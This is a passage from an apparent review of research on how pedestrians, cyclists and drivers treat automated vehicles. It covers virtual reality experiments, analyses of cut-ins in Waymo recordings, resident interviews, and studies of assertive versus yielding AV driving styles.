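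A slow shuttle can put pedestrians in danger even if it always stops for them. Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, used field and laboratory studies to examine the Med City Mover, a shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota. They found more overtaking near the shuttle, including at crossings. Some of this was what road engineers call multiple threat passing, in which one vehicle stops for a pedestrian and hides them from a driver in the next lane, who carries on through the crossing. Morris and colleagues blame the shuttle's very low speed, the queues this caused and its poor communication with other road users.

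Pedestrians may add to this danger by relaxing too soon. In a 2021 virtual reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues in Versailles, summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), 30 younger and 30 older people crossed a two-way street with both AVs and human-driven cars. They hesitated before crossing in front of an AV and took longer to get across. But when an AV gave way in the near lane while a human-driven car approached in the far lane, they tended to accept shorter gaps. The AV's stop may have made the whole road seem safe, although they couldn't tell from it what the other driver would do.

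### Cyclists who have the right of way

Vlakveld and colleagues asked whether cyclists would insist on their right of way in front of an AV. They showed 1,009 Dutch cyclists animated videos, from a cyclist's viewpoint, of a car and a bicycle approaching the same junction. Road markings required the car to give way, but it kept a constant speed, and the video stopped shortly before one of the two would have to brake. Participants then said whether they would slow down or keep cycling, and what they thought the car would do. Each participant saw three cars at each of five junctions.

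| Approaching car | Cyclists who would slow down | Cyclists who expected the car to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| AV | 41% | 72% |
| Human-driven car | 31% | 79% |
| AV showing the word "GO" | 24% | 84% |

Cyclists were therefore more likely to give way to an AV than to a human driver, unless the AV had a display telling them to go. The main reason seems to be distrust rather than courtesy. In 26% of encounters with the AV, participants said they would slow down and the car wouldn't, compared with 19% for the human-driven car. The less participants trusted AVs, the more often they slowed down for one (correlation of about 0.37).

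Before the experiment, each participant watched a one-minute video that was positive, neutral or negative about AVs. After the negative video, which mentioned a fatal crash, about 48% would have slowed down for the AV without a display, compared with about 38% after either of the others. Even 38% is higher than the 31% for the human-driven car, so bad publicity can't explain all of the difference between the two vehicles.

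The experiment may have made the AV without a display look worse than it would on its own. Participants had learned that the other AV showed "GO" when it had detected them and was about to yield, so when no such message appeared, some may have concluded that the car hadn't seen them. An earlier online survey with photographs, which showed AVs as ordinary cars with a "self-driving" sign, found no difference in whether cyclists would slow down. Vlakveld and colleagues think their own AV, modelled on Google's well-known prototype, was easier to recognise.

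Giving up your right of way is also easier on a screen, where you don't have to pedal back up to speed after slowing down. This would raise all three figures in the table, so the comparison between the cars is more reliable than the percentages.

### Who is more willing to cross?

Winter and colleagues ran five studies with 4,819 participants in total. The first three compared people's stated willingness to cross in front of AVs and human-driven vehicles. In the first, participants from India were generally more willing to cross than Americans, and whether a vehicle had a driver made no significant difference to them. Americans, especially women, tended to be less willing to cross in front of a driverless vehicle.

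Among Americans, fear helped explain this reluctance in both men and women, and happiness also helped explain it in women. In the last of the five studies, willingness to cross in front of a driverless vehicle was also associated with anger, surprise, familiarity with the technology, how much fun people thought it was and how wary they were of new technology in general. These associations don't prove that emotions drive the decision, because someone who has decided that it's unsafe to cross may report fear as a result.

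Australians gave the opposite answer to Americans. *Wait or cross?* summarises a 2022 survey in which 493 people in Australia said they were more likely to make a risky crossing in front of an AV than in front of a human driver. They considered crossing in front of the AV less dangerous and trusted the AV more. The two results needn't reflect a national difference, because the Australian survey was specifically about risky crossings. A person might feel uneasy about AVs in general but still prefer to step out in front of one than in front of a human driver, if they had to choose.

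Pedestrians' reactions also differed by age and gender in some trials on real streets. In the CityMobil2 videos, women and older people were more cautious around the shuttles than men and younger people. Researchers at the Swiss institute Empa saw a similar difference by age over two days with a self-parking car at a large supermarket, according to swiss.tech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles*. Older pedestrians were more afraid and looked for eye contact with somebody in charge, while younger ones were more confident or barely impressed. In the Greenwich survey, women rated the risks higher than men did, but men and women did not differ significantly in how they crossed. Observers saw only 66 people cross in front of them, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

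### Police, parents and other people crossing

A pedestrian who doesn't fear a collision may still fear a fine or a disapproving look. Şahin and colleagues added this to the game-of-chicken argument. In their example, crossing first is worth 1 to the pedestrian and waiting is worth −1. If the AV is certain to stop, the pedestrian should cross. But suppose there is also a 20% chance of a penalty worth 10 (an invented figure). The expected value of crossing is then:

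1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1

This is no better than waiting, even though the pedestrian is in no danger. So rules and social pressure could protect AVs even if nobody fears the vehicles.

Şahin and colleagues had 36 people play a virtual reality game in which they delivered pizza across a street. Traffic came in two waves, with a gap of about three seconds between them. Players could cross in the gap, in front of the second wave, or wait until all the vehicles had passed. They knew that an AV would always stop for them. Human drivers stopped half of the time when players gestured to them.

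When players didn't know whether the driver would stop, they crossed in front of AVs 73% of the time and in front of human drivers 26% of the time. When Şahin and colleagues compared only encounters with an equal risk of a crash, the rates were nearly the same, at 71% for AVs and 72% for human drivers. They conclude that players were responding to the risk and not the automation.

The first comparison is convincing evidence that people take advantage of a vehicle they know will stop. The second is weaker, partly because it leaves out the human-driven encounters in which players crossed early without asking and those in which the driver would have refused to stop. This selection may help explain the close match between 71% and 72%, and 36 players are too few to rule out a modest effect of automation.

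Whether players crossed depended heavily on who else was at the kerb. The table gives the share of encounters in which players crossed, with both types of vehicle combined.

| Who else was there | Human drivers might not stop | Equal risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 38% | 81% |
| A police officer | 16% | 36% |
| A mother and child, waiting | 39% | 73% |
| Someone walking across | 74% | 100% |

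The police officer had this effect even though crossing wasn't illegal in the game. If the officer noticed a player holding up traffic, the player scored nothing for that delivery, but half of the officers never noticed. An occasional small penalty was enough to deter many players. The effect of the person walking across is harder to interpret. That person stopped the traffic, so players who followed may have been taking a safe opportunity to cross rather than copying bad behaviour.

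The mother and child made little difference overall, but there was one hint that people behave less considerately around AVs. When the risk of a crash was equal, players were 19 percentage points less likely to cross in front of a human driver if the mother and child were watching, but the pair had no such effect when the vehicle was an AV. Şahin and colleagues tested several differences of this kind and only this one was significant, so it could easily be chance. Most players said they would follow the rules in front of children in real life, where a child might copy them and get hurt.

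Being in a hurry affected people's decisions here, as it does for drivers. Players crossed in 49% of encounters when they had to be quick to earn a bonus, and in 35% when they had plenty of time.

### How behaviour changes with experience

Şahin and colleagues told players that AVs always stop because they wanted to imitate people who had lived with such vehicles for years. The pedestrians in Delft and Greenwich had no such assurance, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. In a virtual reality experiment with 180 people, cited by Şahin and colleagues, participants waited longer before crossing when the traffic included AVs. In a 2019 Dutch experiment, most people refused a four-second gap in front of a slow AV, while more than half accepted it in front of an ordinary car. However, the type of vehicle had no significant effect in the full analysis.

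People can learn quickly, though. Some teenagers in the 180-person experiment realised that the vehicles reacted to them and began stepping on and off the road to play with them. In another virtual reality study, AVs never gave way. After a few had passed, participants crossed anyway to save time, relying on what they had heard about emergency braking even though no AV had stopped for them.

Virtual reality experiments are better at showing that such learning is possible than at showing how common it will be. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, examined 31 experiments published up to 2020. They note that people take more risks when they can't get hurt, and cross with less time before a vehicle reaches them than they would on a real road. In 29 of the 31 experiments, participants dealt with only one vehicle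 at a time. In five of the 31, the AV slowed down in every trial, which may itself have taught participants to step out without looking.

Real trials have the opposite problem, because people rarely meet the vehicles often enough to learn anything. The Greenwich trial had four pods, which researchers observed for five weeks, mostly around lunchtime. Hulse suggests that pedestrians who are cautious at first might experiment as they get used to AVs, and that riskier habits could persist if they work. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same pedestrians for months on streets where AVs are common, and compare how they cross in front of AVs and human drivers travelling at the same speed.

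## How do people behave around driverless cars on public roads?

In the largest comparison so far, drivers cut in about two metres closer ahead of Waymo's cars than ahead of other cars. But Waymo made the recordings before 2021, when most of its cars probably had a person at the wheel. Among people who live alongside robotaxis, more describe hanging back than pushing in, and a few stop the cars for fun. Videos also show people offering to let an automated vehicle go first, but the vehicle misses the offer.

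### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares drivers who moved into the lane just ahead of a Waymo car with drivers who did the same to another car nearby. The data come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings from the sensors on Waymo's cars. Each recording tracks the Waymo car and the road users around it ten times a second.

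The researchers kept 25,906 recordings from highways and main roads in which the Waymo drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds. A program then searched these for cut-ins using eight criteria. For example, the lane change had to take between 0.5 and 6 seconds, and the car cutting in had to be within 25 metres of the car it moved in front of. The main measure was the gap at entry, which is the distance between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind when the former crosses into the lane.

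| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of another car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap from 5 m to under 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference in gaps is small by the usual convention (*d* = −0.22). If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one ahead of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Both medians are far below the two-second gap that the Highway Code advises on fast roads (28 metres at 50 km/h). This is partly because the program excluded drivers who moved in further ahead, so the figures describe close cut-ins rather than lane changes in general.

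When drivers cut in ahead of Waymo cars, about 68% of the gaps were under 10 metres, compared with 52% ahead of human drivers. But gaps under 5 metres were more common ahead of human drivers, which is odd if people are exploiting AVs as far as they can. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo brakes so reliably that gaps rarely get that small. Measurement error could also explain the difference. For cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, the sensors measured the distance from the Waymo itself. For the rest, they estimated the gap between two other vehicles up to 75 metres away. Larger errors in those estimates would produce more very short gaps and more long ones.

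Cars cutting in ahead of the Waymo were also travelling faster. To check whether speed explained the result, Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cut-ins where the car behind was doing 40–65 km/h. The median gap was still shorter ahead of the Waymo, at 7.51 metres rather than 9.25. At 50 km/h, those gaps are equivalent to 0.54 and 0.67 seconds. Speed therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, although they didn't account for road type or how busy the road was.

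The paper's figures for another measure, minimum distance, are inconsistent with its definition. Minimum distance is defined as the shortest distance between the two cars during the lane change, which includes the moment of entry, so it can't be longer than the gap at entry. Yet ahead of Waymo cars the median minimum distance was 12.10 metres and the median gap was 7.58 metres, and the figures for other cars have the same problem. Perhaps the researchers measured minimum distance between the centres of the cars, which would add roughly a car's length, but they define both measures as bumper to bumper. The inconsistency doesn't show that the gaps are wrong, but it is a good reason for another team to repeat the analysis before anyone relies on the exact figures.

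### Who was driving the Waymo?

A human may have been driving some of these "AVs". According to Waymo's *FAQ*, the recordings are an unlabelled mixture of manual and automated driving, and they aren't suitable for drawing conclusions about how any real vehicle behaves. Researchers therefore can't tell how many of the 706 cut-ins happened in front of a car that was driving itself. This hardly matters if people react to how a Waymo looks, which is much the same either way, but if they react to how it drives, the manual trips will have made the difference look smaller than it is.

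The recordings are also old. Waymo released them in 2021 and has since added only extra detail about the same 103,354 clips, as Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* A study published in 2026 that uses them therefore describes traffic from before 2021.

The dataset doesn't record whether anyone was visible at the wheel, but someone usually must have been. Manual driving needs a driver, and commercial rides without one began in San Francisco only in June 2022, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). Waymo was running some empty cars in the suburbs of Phoenix by 2020, so a few of the drivers may have cut in ahead of one. Most of them probably saw a car with bulky sensors and a person in the driver's seat, like the "self-driving" Prius in Soni and colleagues' field experiment. The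 recordings therefore provide very little evidence of how people treat a car with nobody in it.

Waymo's cars have also changed since then. Zhang, Chung and colleagues filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023 and compared them with the public recordings. When the lights turned green, the robotaxis crossed the junction about two seconds behind the car in front, closer than any Waymo in the public recordings. The researchers saw this only seven times, and the roads or the method of measurement may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that the older cars were more hesitant. Robotaxis have since become more assertive, which may have changed how people treat them.

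The same comparison found that the public recordings contain too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking. One likely reason is that Waymo's software smooths the movements of everything it tracks. Smoothing could distort the gaps for both groups in the study by Alhuraish and colleagues, possibly by different amounts.

The result is also less certain than it looks because some cut-ins may have been counted twice. According to Waymo's *Motion* page, the company cuts each 20-second recording into overlapping 9-second windows. The same cut-in can therefore appear in two windows, and none of the eight criteria removes duplicates. Double counting would probably leave the medians about the same, but it would make a chance difference look more convincing.

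### Are drivers exploiting the AV or just trusting its brakes?

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be deliberately exploiting the AV because they know it won't speed up to close the gap or sound its horn. Or they may have learned, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and reliably, so a shorter gap no longer seems risky. Drivers could adjust in this second way without thinking about it, and both explanations could apply to the same driver.

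The researchers think the cars' speeds support the idea that drivers exploit AVs. Cars cutting in ahead of a Waymo were typically 6.90 km/h faster than the Waymo, while those cutting in ahead of other cars were typically 3.83 km/h faster than the car behind. They interpret this as drivers approaching the AV fast and expecting it to make room. But a faster car also pulls away once it is in front. At 6.90 km/h faster, a car that enters 7.58 metres ahead is about 9.5 metres ahead one second later, almost exactly the median gap for other cars.

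The speed figures are also inconsistent. The paper defines the difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind, but reports that it was zero or negative in 91.4% of the Waymo cases, which is impossible if the median is +6.90. Most likely, the sign was reversed and the car cutting in was usually at least as fast as the Waymo.

If so, many of these drivers may have been overtaking a slow car and moving back in. They could reasonably accept a shorter gap, whoever was driving the car behind, because the gap was about to grow. The speed-matched check doesn't rule this out, because it matched the speed of the car behind, not the difference in speed between the two cars.

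Most of the cut-ins also seem to have had little effect on the Waymo. It typically slowed by 2.42 km/h over the next two seconds, compared with 1.42 km/h for other cars. Its deceleration was about 0.3 m/s², closer to easing off the accelerator than to braking, so the typical cut-in didn't force the kind of abrupt change that the *Convention on Road Traffic* prohibits.

A few lane changes were worse. In one that Alhuraish and colleagues replay, a car moved into the Waymo's lane 7.6 metres ahead of it and then slowed sharply. By the end of the lane change, the car was 5 metres ahead, and the two would have collided 1.1 seconds later if neither had changed speed. The Waymo slowed, and the danger passed within three seconds.

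### Changing lanes and following

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, a study of the same recordings, found that people treated Waymo cars slightly better in some ways. It examined 7,636 lane changes, covering both the driver changing lanes and the driver just behind in the new lane. An algorithm sorted each group's driving into two types, which the researchers labelled "cooperative" and "defective". Drivers behind counted as cooperative if they tended to slow down rather than speed up during the lane change, and drivers changing lanes did if they moved over slowly and gently.

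| Who changed lanes, and who was behind | Lane changes | Changing lanes "cooperatively" | "Cooperative" behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver ahead of human driver | 5,397 | 57% | 25% |
| Human driver ahead of Waymo | 1,706 | 61% | 33% |
| Waymo ahead of human driver | 533 | 69% | 32% |

Human drivers made room for a lane-changing Waymo 32% of the time, compared with 25% for another human driver. This is the closest the recordings come to a direct measure of giving way to an AV, and the result is the opposite of what the cut-ins suggest. The gap of 7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 11 points, assuming the events are independent).

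But a Waymo that moves over slowly without speeding up may force the driver behind to brake, and the algorithm would count that as cooperation. The study also includes only successful lane changes, so it would have missed any attempts that people blocked.

Drivers were also slightly more likely to move in gently ahead of a Waymo (61%) than ahead of a human driver (57%). This doesn't contradict the finding about shorter gaps, because the algorithm measured the smoothness of the manoeuvre and the speed gained, not the distance left behind.

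Both studies use the same dataset, so they share its weaknesses. The lane-change researchers say they were mainly demonstrating a method, and that the recordings are too inaccurate to support firm conclusions. Together, the results look more like small differences in how traffic flows around a cautious car than widespread bullying.

Research on following distances is about as mixed. According to the review of earlier work in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud (2023) used recordings that include AVs from the ride-hailing company Lyft and found that drivers followed AVs at shorter and steadier time gaps than they followed human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' 2022 analysis of Waymo recordings, which also found shorter time gaps behind AVs but more erratic driving. Soni and colleagues' experiment found no significant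 difference.

Drivers may keep further back from larger AVs. In a motorway simulator, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found that the share of following time people spent close behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1% when more of the trucks were automated. Lasting differences between individual drivers mattered more than anything the researchers varied.

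Following distance is only an indirect measure of courtesy in any case, so none of this shows whether drivers let AVs go first.

### What residents say

Interviews let people who share the road with robotaxis explain what they were trying to do. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operate. Participants had to encounter AVs regularly, so they were describing experience, which most survey respondents have to imagine. The table shows how many participants mentioned each response.

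| Response to AVs | Participants (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious | 19 |
| Waiting for the AV to pass | 17 |
| Slowing down to leave it more room | 15 |
| Criticising, avoiding, protesting against or attacking AVs | 14 |
| Speeding up to overtake it | 10 |
| Taking advantage of it | 10 |

More participants talked about letting an AV pass than about taking advantage of one, but they weren't necessarily being polite. One pedestrian stopped for an AV at night because they didn't want to be hit, and another preferred to wait until an empty car had gone. Distrust seems to explain much of the waiting, as it did with the Dutch cyclists in Vlakveld and colleagues' experiment.

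Participants who took advantage of AVs were confident that the cars would brake. One, who had often ridden in robotaxis and was sure they would stop for pedestrians, said, "I can definitely merge in front of that robot car". Millard-Ball's game-of-chicken argument predicts this. The participant's confidence also suggests that some people get bolder as they learn how the cars behave. But familiarity doesn't always lead people to take advantage of AVs. Another participant was so used to AVs that they no longer distinguished them from other cars.

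The absence of a driver may reduce anger in some encounters with AVs, but hesitant driving can provoke it. Ten of the interview participants said they felt less anger around AVs, because there was nobody to be angry with or because the car didn't react. One had stopped engaging in road rage altogether. Seventeen described more frustration or anger, for instance when an AV hesitated at a junction or got stuck.

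These numbers can't be read as percentages of the population, because the table counts people who mentioned something, including things they had seen others do, and the same person could appear in several rows. Seven participants came from an online forum about self-driving cars, and some comments were about Tesla's driver-assistance system rather than AVs. The interviews ended by April 2024, so they describe an earlier generation of robotaxis.

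Hauber, Preis and Engeln (2026) found something similar in San Francisco. For *Calibrating Autonomous Vehicles' Prosociality in Interaction with Human Road Users*, they interviewed 28 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers and made 13 observations, 11 of them from inside an AV. Drivers said they exploited overly cautious AVs, for instance by cutting in.

People's priorities for the cars depended on how they were travelling. All the cyclists and 77% of the pedestrians put defensive, considerate driving first, compared with 42% of the drivers. The groups were tiny (10 of 13 pedestrians and 5 of 12 drivers would give the same percentages), but the difference makes sense because a car that always stops helps pedestrians and delays the drivers behind it. The AVs were consistently defensive around pedestrians and cyclists and more assertive with other vehicles. Some made tight passes at narrow points,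 and the researchers judged three of the AVs' manoeuvres to be safety-critical.

Passengers in China have noticed people cutting in too. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger said that the robotaxi doesn't dare compete for a lane, but "other cars dare to cut in front of it". Participants complained that its caution often led to hard braking. Another said that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield to you. If drivers there don't yield to each other either, they may be treating the robotaxi like any other car, and it may just handle this worse than human drivers do.

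### Stopping robotaxis on purpose

Some people obstruct AVs even though, unlike cutting in, it doesn't get them anywhere sooner. One resident whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed waited until the last second before stepping off the kerb to make an AV stop, and said it had become "really fun to play with them". A cyclist rode slower and slower in front of a car run by Cruise, a former robotaxi company, until the car stopped completely.

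These people seem to have enjoyed controlling a machine that always responds, like the teenagers who stepped on and off the road in a virtual reality experiment. The cyclist gave up time to see what would happen. The game of chicken doesn't quite describe these encounters, because the people weren't competing with the AV for the road. This kind of obstruction may fade as the novelty wears off, but drivers will still have a reason to cut in.

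Others object to AVs being on the road at all. The 14 participants in the "resisting" category mentioned protests and attacks, but also complaining on social media and changing routes to avoid the cars, so they should not all be counted as saboteurs. Someone who blocks a robotaxi in protest might do so even if it drove perfectly.

Neither the interviews nor the Waymo recordings show how common deliberate obstruction is. It was rare in the Greenwich trial, but that trial used slow pods with a steward on board, so the rate for empty robotaxis could be quite different.

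### When an AV doesn't take its turn

Sometimes people give way and the AV doesn't recognise it. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly by enthusiasts trying out self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples, in which a family of four is waiting to cross a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. As the car slows, the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family start to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back seat then apologises through the window and explains that it is a self-driving car.

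The family offered to wait, but the car did not go first. It then appeared to give way to them, but did not recognise that they had accepted. A human driver would probably have waved back or driven on within a second or two.

Encounters like this also cause problems for research. An observer who records only who moves first would conclude that the family had gone ahead of the AV, and would miss their attempt to let it through. Counting who goes first will therefore make people look less courteous towards AVs than they are, unless researchers also look at earlier offers to give way.

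People often offer to give way without waving. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Brown explains that road users combine different movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A driver who slows slightly before a narrow gap is briefly inviting the oncoming driver to go first, and the oncoming driver accepts by keeping up speed. If the oncoming driver slows down as well, neither can tell whether this is a refusal or another offer.

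The same thing still happens at four-way stops, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). Brown, who has filmed AVs in the United States, says they stop and wait a very long time before going. Sometimes they then set off at the same moment as another car, and stop again. The other driver may have waited out of courtesy, but after a few seconds most people will assume the AV isn't going.

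His colleague Hannah Pelikan has spent long periods riding on and filming self-driving shuttle buses. She argues that stopping out of uncertainty creates a new problem for everyone around the vehicle. If people are making space, she says, the vehicle should speed up quickly and use it. This is difficult because the software has to distinguish a driver who is slowing down to let the vehicle through from one who is slowing down to park, and a mistake could cause a crash.

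Brown and his colleagues chose these episodes because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often AVs miss an offer. Enthusiasts may also be more likely to upload a ride when something strange happens. But the problem was common enough for 25 of Nordhoff and colleagues' 52 participants to bring up the AV's lack of clear communication, including doubts about whether it understood hand signals, eye contact or a horn. Drivers who keep offering and getting no response may eventually stop, which could look the same as a lack of respect for machines. No study has tested whether drivers do this.

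AVs can also misread people with the authority to direct traffic. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis to fix how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where police officers or city workers direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan, 2026), an article on the car website InsideEVs, describes a separate incident in which a robotaxi in California met a rolling road block, where highway patrol officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. The robotaxi tried to drive past, and the officers had to stop it.

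Waymo can update the software, but an automated vehicle that goes whenever somebody waves it on would create a different danger. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't really a police officer.

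## Do people give way more to an assertive automated vehicle?

Drivers nearly always go second when an AV won't stop, but only because they have to. Nobody has shown that people are more courteous to AVs that drive assertively. Assertive driving helps other drivers tell who is going first, but they find the encounter more stressful.

### Three AVs at the same junction

In a 2025 experiment, 50 drivers from New York City wore virtual reality headsets and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through a junction 12 times. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* reports how they felt about the AVs they met. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the drivers and the AVs went first.

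The junction had no traffic lights, and both roads had yield signs. The AV matched the driver's speed on the approach so that they would arrive together. In three of the four layouts, the car on the right then had the right of way. In the fourth, the cars came from opposite directions and both turned left, so neither clearly had priority. The AVs all looked the same, but the researchers programmed them to behave in three ways:

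- The **yielding** AV slowed down, crept up to the junction at a low, constant speed and then drove on.
- The **unyielding** AV drove through without giving way.
- The **responsive** AV used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. It kept track of the other car's movements and crossed when the network judged it appropriate.

The table shows how often the human driver went first. The "all encounters" column includes the layout with no clear priority.

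| AV | All encounters | Human had the right of way | AV had the right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 151 of 199 (76%) | 61 of 75 (81%) | 54 of 75 (72%) |
| Responsive | 116 of 200 (58%) | 52 of 75 (69%) | 34 of 75 (45%) |
| Unyielding | 10 of 195 (5%) | 4 of 74 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |

The yielding AV still went first in 24% of encounters. Some drivers didn't realise that it was letting them go. "I just waited there until they eventually went," one said. An observer might mistake this confusion for courtesy towards the AV.

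### Why going second isn't courtesy

Letting an AV go first is courteous only if the driver has a real choice, and a driver who meets the unyielding AV must go second or risk a crash. The AV went first in 185 of 195 encounters, but this reflects how the researchers programmed it and is almost no evidence of how considerate the drivers were. When the drivers had the right of way, the AV still went first in 70 of 74 encounters, by taking priority rather than being given it. Counting only who went second would therefore make the least considerate AV look like the one people treated best.

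Some of the drivers who went second barely had to give way. Broaddus and colleagues built a simple model of how drivers accelerated and braked, based on where both cars had been over the previous three seconds. In a layout where both cars turned left and the human had priority, drivers in the model braked as a yielding or responsive AV crossed close in front of them. When the unyielding AV crossed first, they accelerated, because it would be gone before they got there.

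To test whether drivers are more courteous to an assertive AV, researchers need encounters in which the driver could safely go first. The 62-driver simulator experiment from 2024 is more relevant here. It found no significant difference in how often drivers gave way to conservative, human-like and aggressive AVs.

An AV on a public road also can't be as assertive as the one in the New York experiment, because it has to brake if somebody pushes in. By acting assertively, it can get undecided drivers to give way, but not those who are sure it will brake. The New York drivers had little chance to learn whether an AV would brake, because they met each AV only four times, in random order, and couldn't tell the AVs apart by sight.

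### What drivers thought of the three AVs

After each encounter, drivers rated how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt. They were most hesitant with the yielding AV, and about equally hesitant with the other two. They felt most relaxed and least stressed with the responsive AV, and least relaxed and most stressed with the unyielding one. How the AV drove accounted for about 15% of the variation in stress, after allowing for other factors, but less than 3% of the variation in hesitation.

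Drivers' comments help explain why an AV that is meant to be polite and always yields can be unpleasant to deal with. One driver wasn't afraid of it but couldn't tell whether it would keep creeping through the junction or wait. Another called its slow approach "pushy aggressive", because people who inch forward in real traffic are often trying to hurry others along.

A third participant said it reminded them of meeting Waymo cars in San Francisco. The participant usually tried to let the Waymo go first, and the two cars would sit facing each other for up to 30 seconds. Gestures didn't work, so the participant normally gave up and went first, much like the family who tried to wave a self-driving car on.

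Of the 34 drivers who commented on the unyielding AV, 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. A few liked how clear it was, and one said its firmness made it easy to know that they should yield. Another driver, who reached the junction before the AV and still had to let it through, said that in real life they would get out of the way but be "judgmental" about it.

Drivers said little about the responsive AV except that it was "comfortable" or "fine". It caused as little hesitation as the unyielding AV but without the stress, which suggests that an AV can be clear without being unyielding.

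These results may not apply to other people or places. The participants were 27 years old on average. The researchers asked drivers who reacted strongly against the unyielding AV whether its behaviour seemed familiar, and all but two said it did, because they expected such driving in New York. People used to calmer traffic might find it more alarming.

### Pedestrians' trust in cautious and aggressive AVs

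Pedestrians trust an AV less when they think it is driving aggressively. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) defined aggressive driving as reacting late and stopping close. They had 30 people, nearly all students, walk on a treadmill to carry balls back and forth across a one-way street in virtual reality. Empty AVs approached in two lanes at 56 km/h. Each participant encountered three driving styles, with and without a traffic light at the crossing.

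| AV's driving style | Distance at which it started to react | Speed when someone was waiting to cross | Distance left when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 m | 14 km/h | 3 m |
| Normal | 30 m | 25 km/h | 2 m |
| Aggressive | 10 m | 56 km/h | 1 m |

All three stopped if a pedestrian stepped into their lane, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

Participants trusted an AV less the more aggressive they thought it was (a correlation of −0.47). The link was weaker when there was a traffic light, presumably because pedestrians could rely on the AV to obey the signal even if it drove aggressively.

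This is weaker evidence for programming AVs to drive gently than it seems. The driving style the researchers programmed was barely correlated with trust (−0.08). Jayaraman and colleagues used participants' own ratings of aggressiveness in their main analysis because these better reflect what people perceived. But someone who distrusts AVs for other reasons may also be quicker to see them as aggressive.

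The aggressive AV could also stop from 56 km/h within 10 metres, which no ordinary car can do. This requires braking at about 12 m/s², but a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 allows only about 7 m/s². On a real street, an AV that reacted this late would hit people, and pedestrians would have good reason to trust it much less than these participants did.

The study measured pedestrians' trust in the AVs, not whether they gave way, and pedestrians who trust an AV more may give way less. Participants' trust was strongly related to how close the AV was when they stepped into its lane and to how long they spent jaywalking. Jayaraman and colleagues had expected people who trusted the AVs more to step out closer to them and jaywalk for longer. If they do, a defensive AV will be better liked but will spend more time waiting for pedestrians.

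### When drivers want an AV to go first

Drivers don't want AVs to yield all the time. Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) showed 103 UK drivers simulated videos of an AV and a human-driven car whose paths either crossed or wove together, with no traffic lights. In some videos the AV had priority, in others the human driver did, and in the rest it was unclear who did. In each case, the AV drove aggressively or defensively, and participants judged how acceptable and safe its behaviour was.

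Participants preferred the AV to go first when it had the right of way and to drive defensively when the human had it. They generally also wanted it to drive defensively when priority was unclear, although they accepted aggressive driving if the paths crossed at low speed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that AVs shouldn't always yield.

When an AV slows down instead of taking its turn, a driver who expected it to go has to work out what it is doing. This may explain why yielding can cause hesitation, as it did in the New York experiment. But Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge videos, so their results show which AV behaviour drivers approve of, not whether drivers would give way to the AV.

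The preference for AVs that assert their priority also depends on everyone agreeing about who has it. At the end of the New York experiment, researchers asked the 50 drivers how they decide whether to yield. Of these, 46 mentioned who arrives first and 36 mentioned which way the other car is turning. Only four mentioned the rule that applied, which is to give way to the car on the right when both arrive together. An AV that correctly took priority under this rule would look to most of these drivers as if it were pushing in. Many German drivers made similar mistakes at Strelau and Deml's deadlocked junction.

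### How engineers put courtesy into software

AV software often chooses how to move by adding up each possible plan's penalties for things like danger, discomfort and slow progress, then picking the plan with the lowest total. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that these penalties usually count only effects on the AV itself. This did little harm while AVs predicted what people would do and kept out of their way. But newer planners also account for how people will react to the AV, so they can learn that cutting in works because the other driver will brake.

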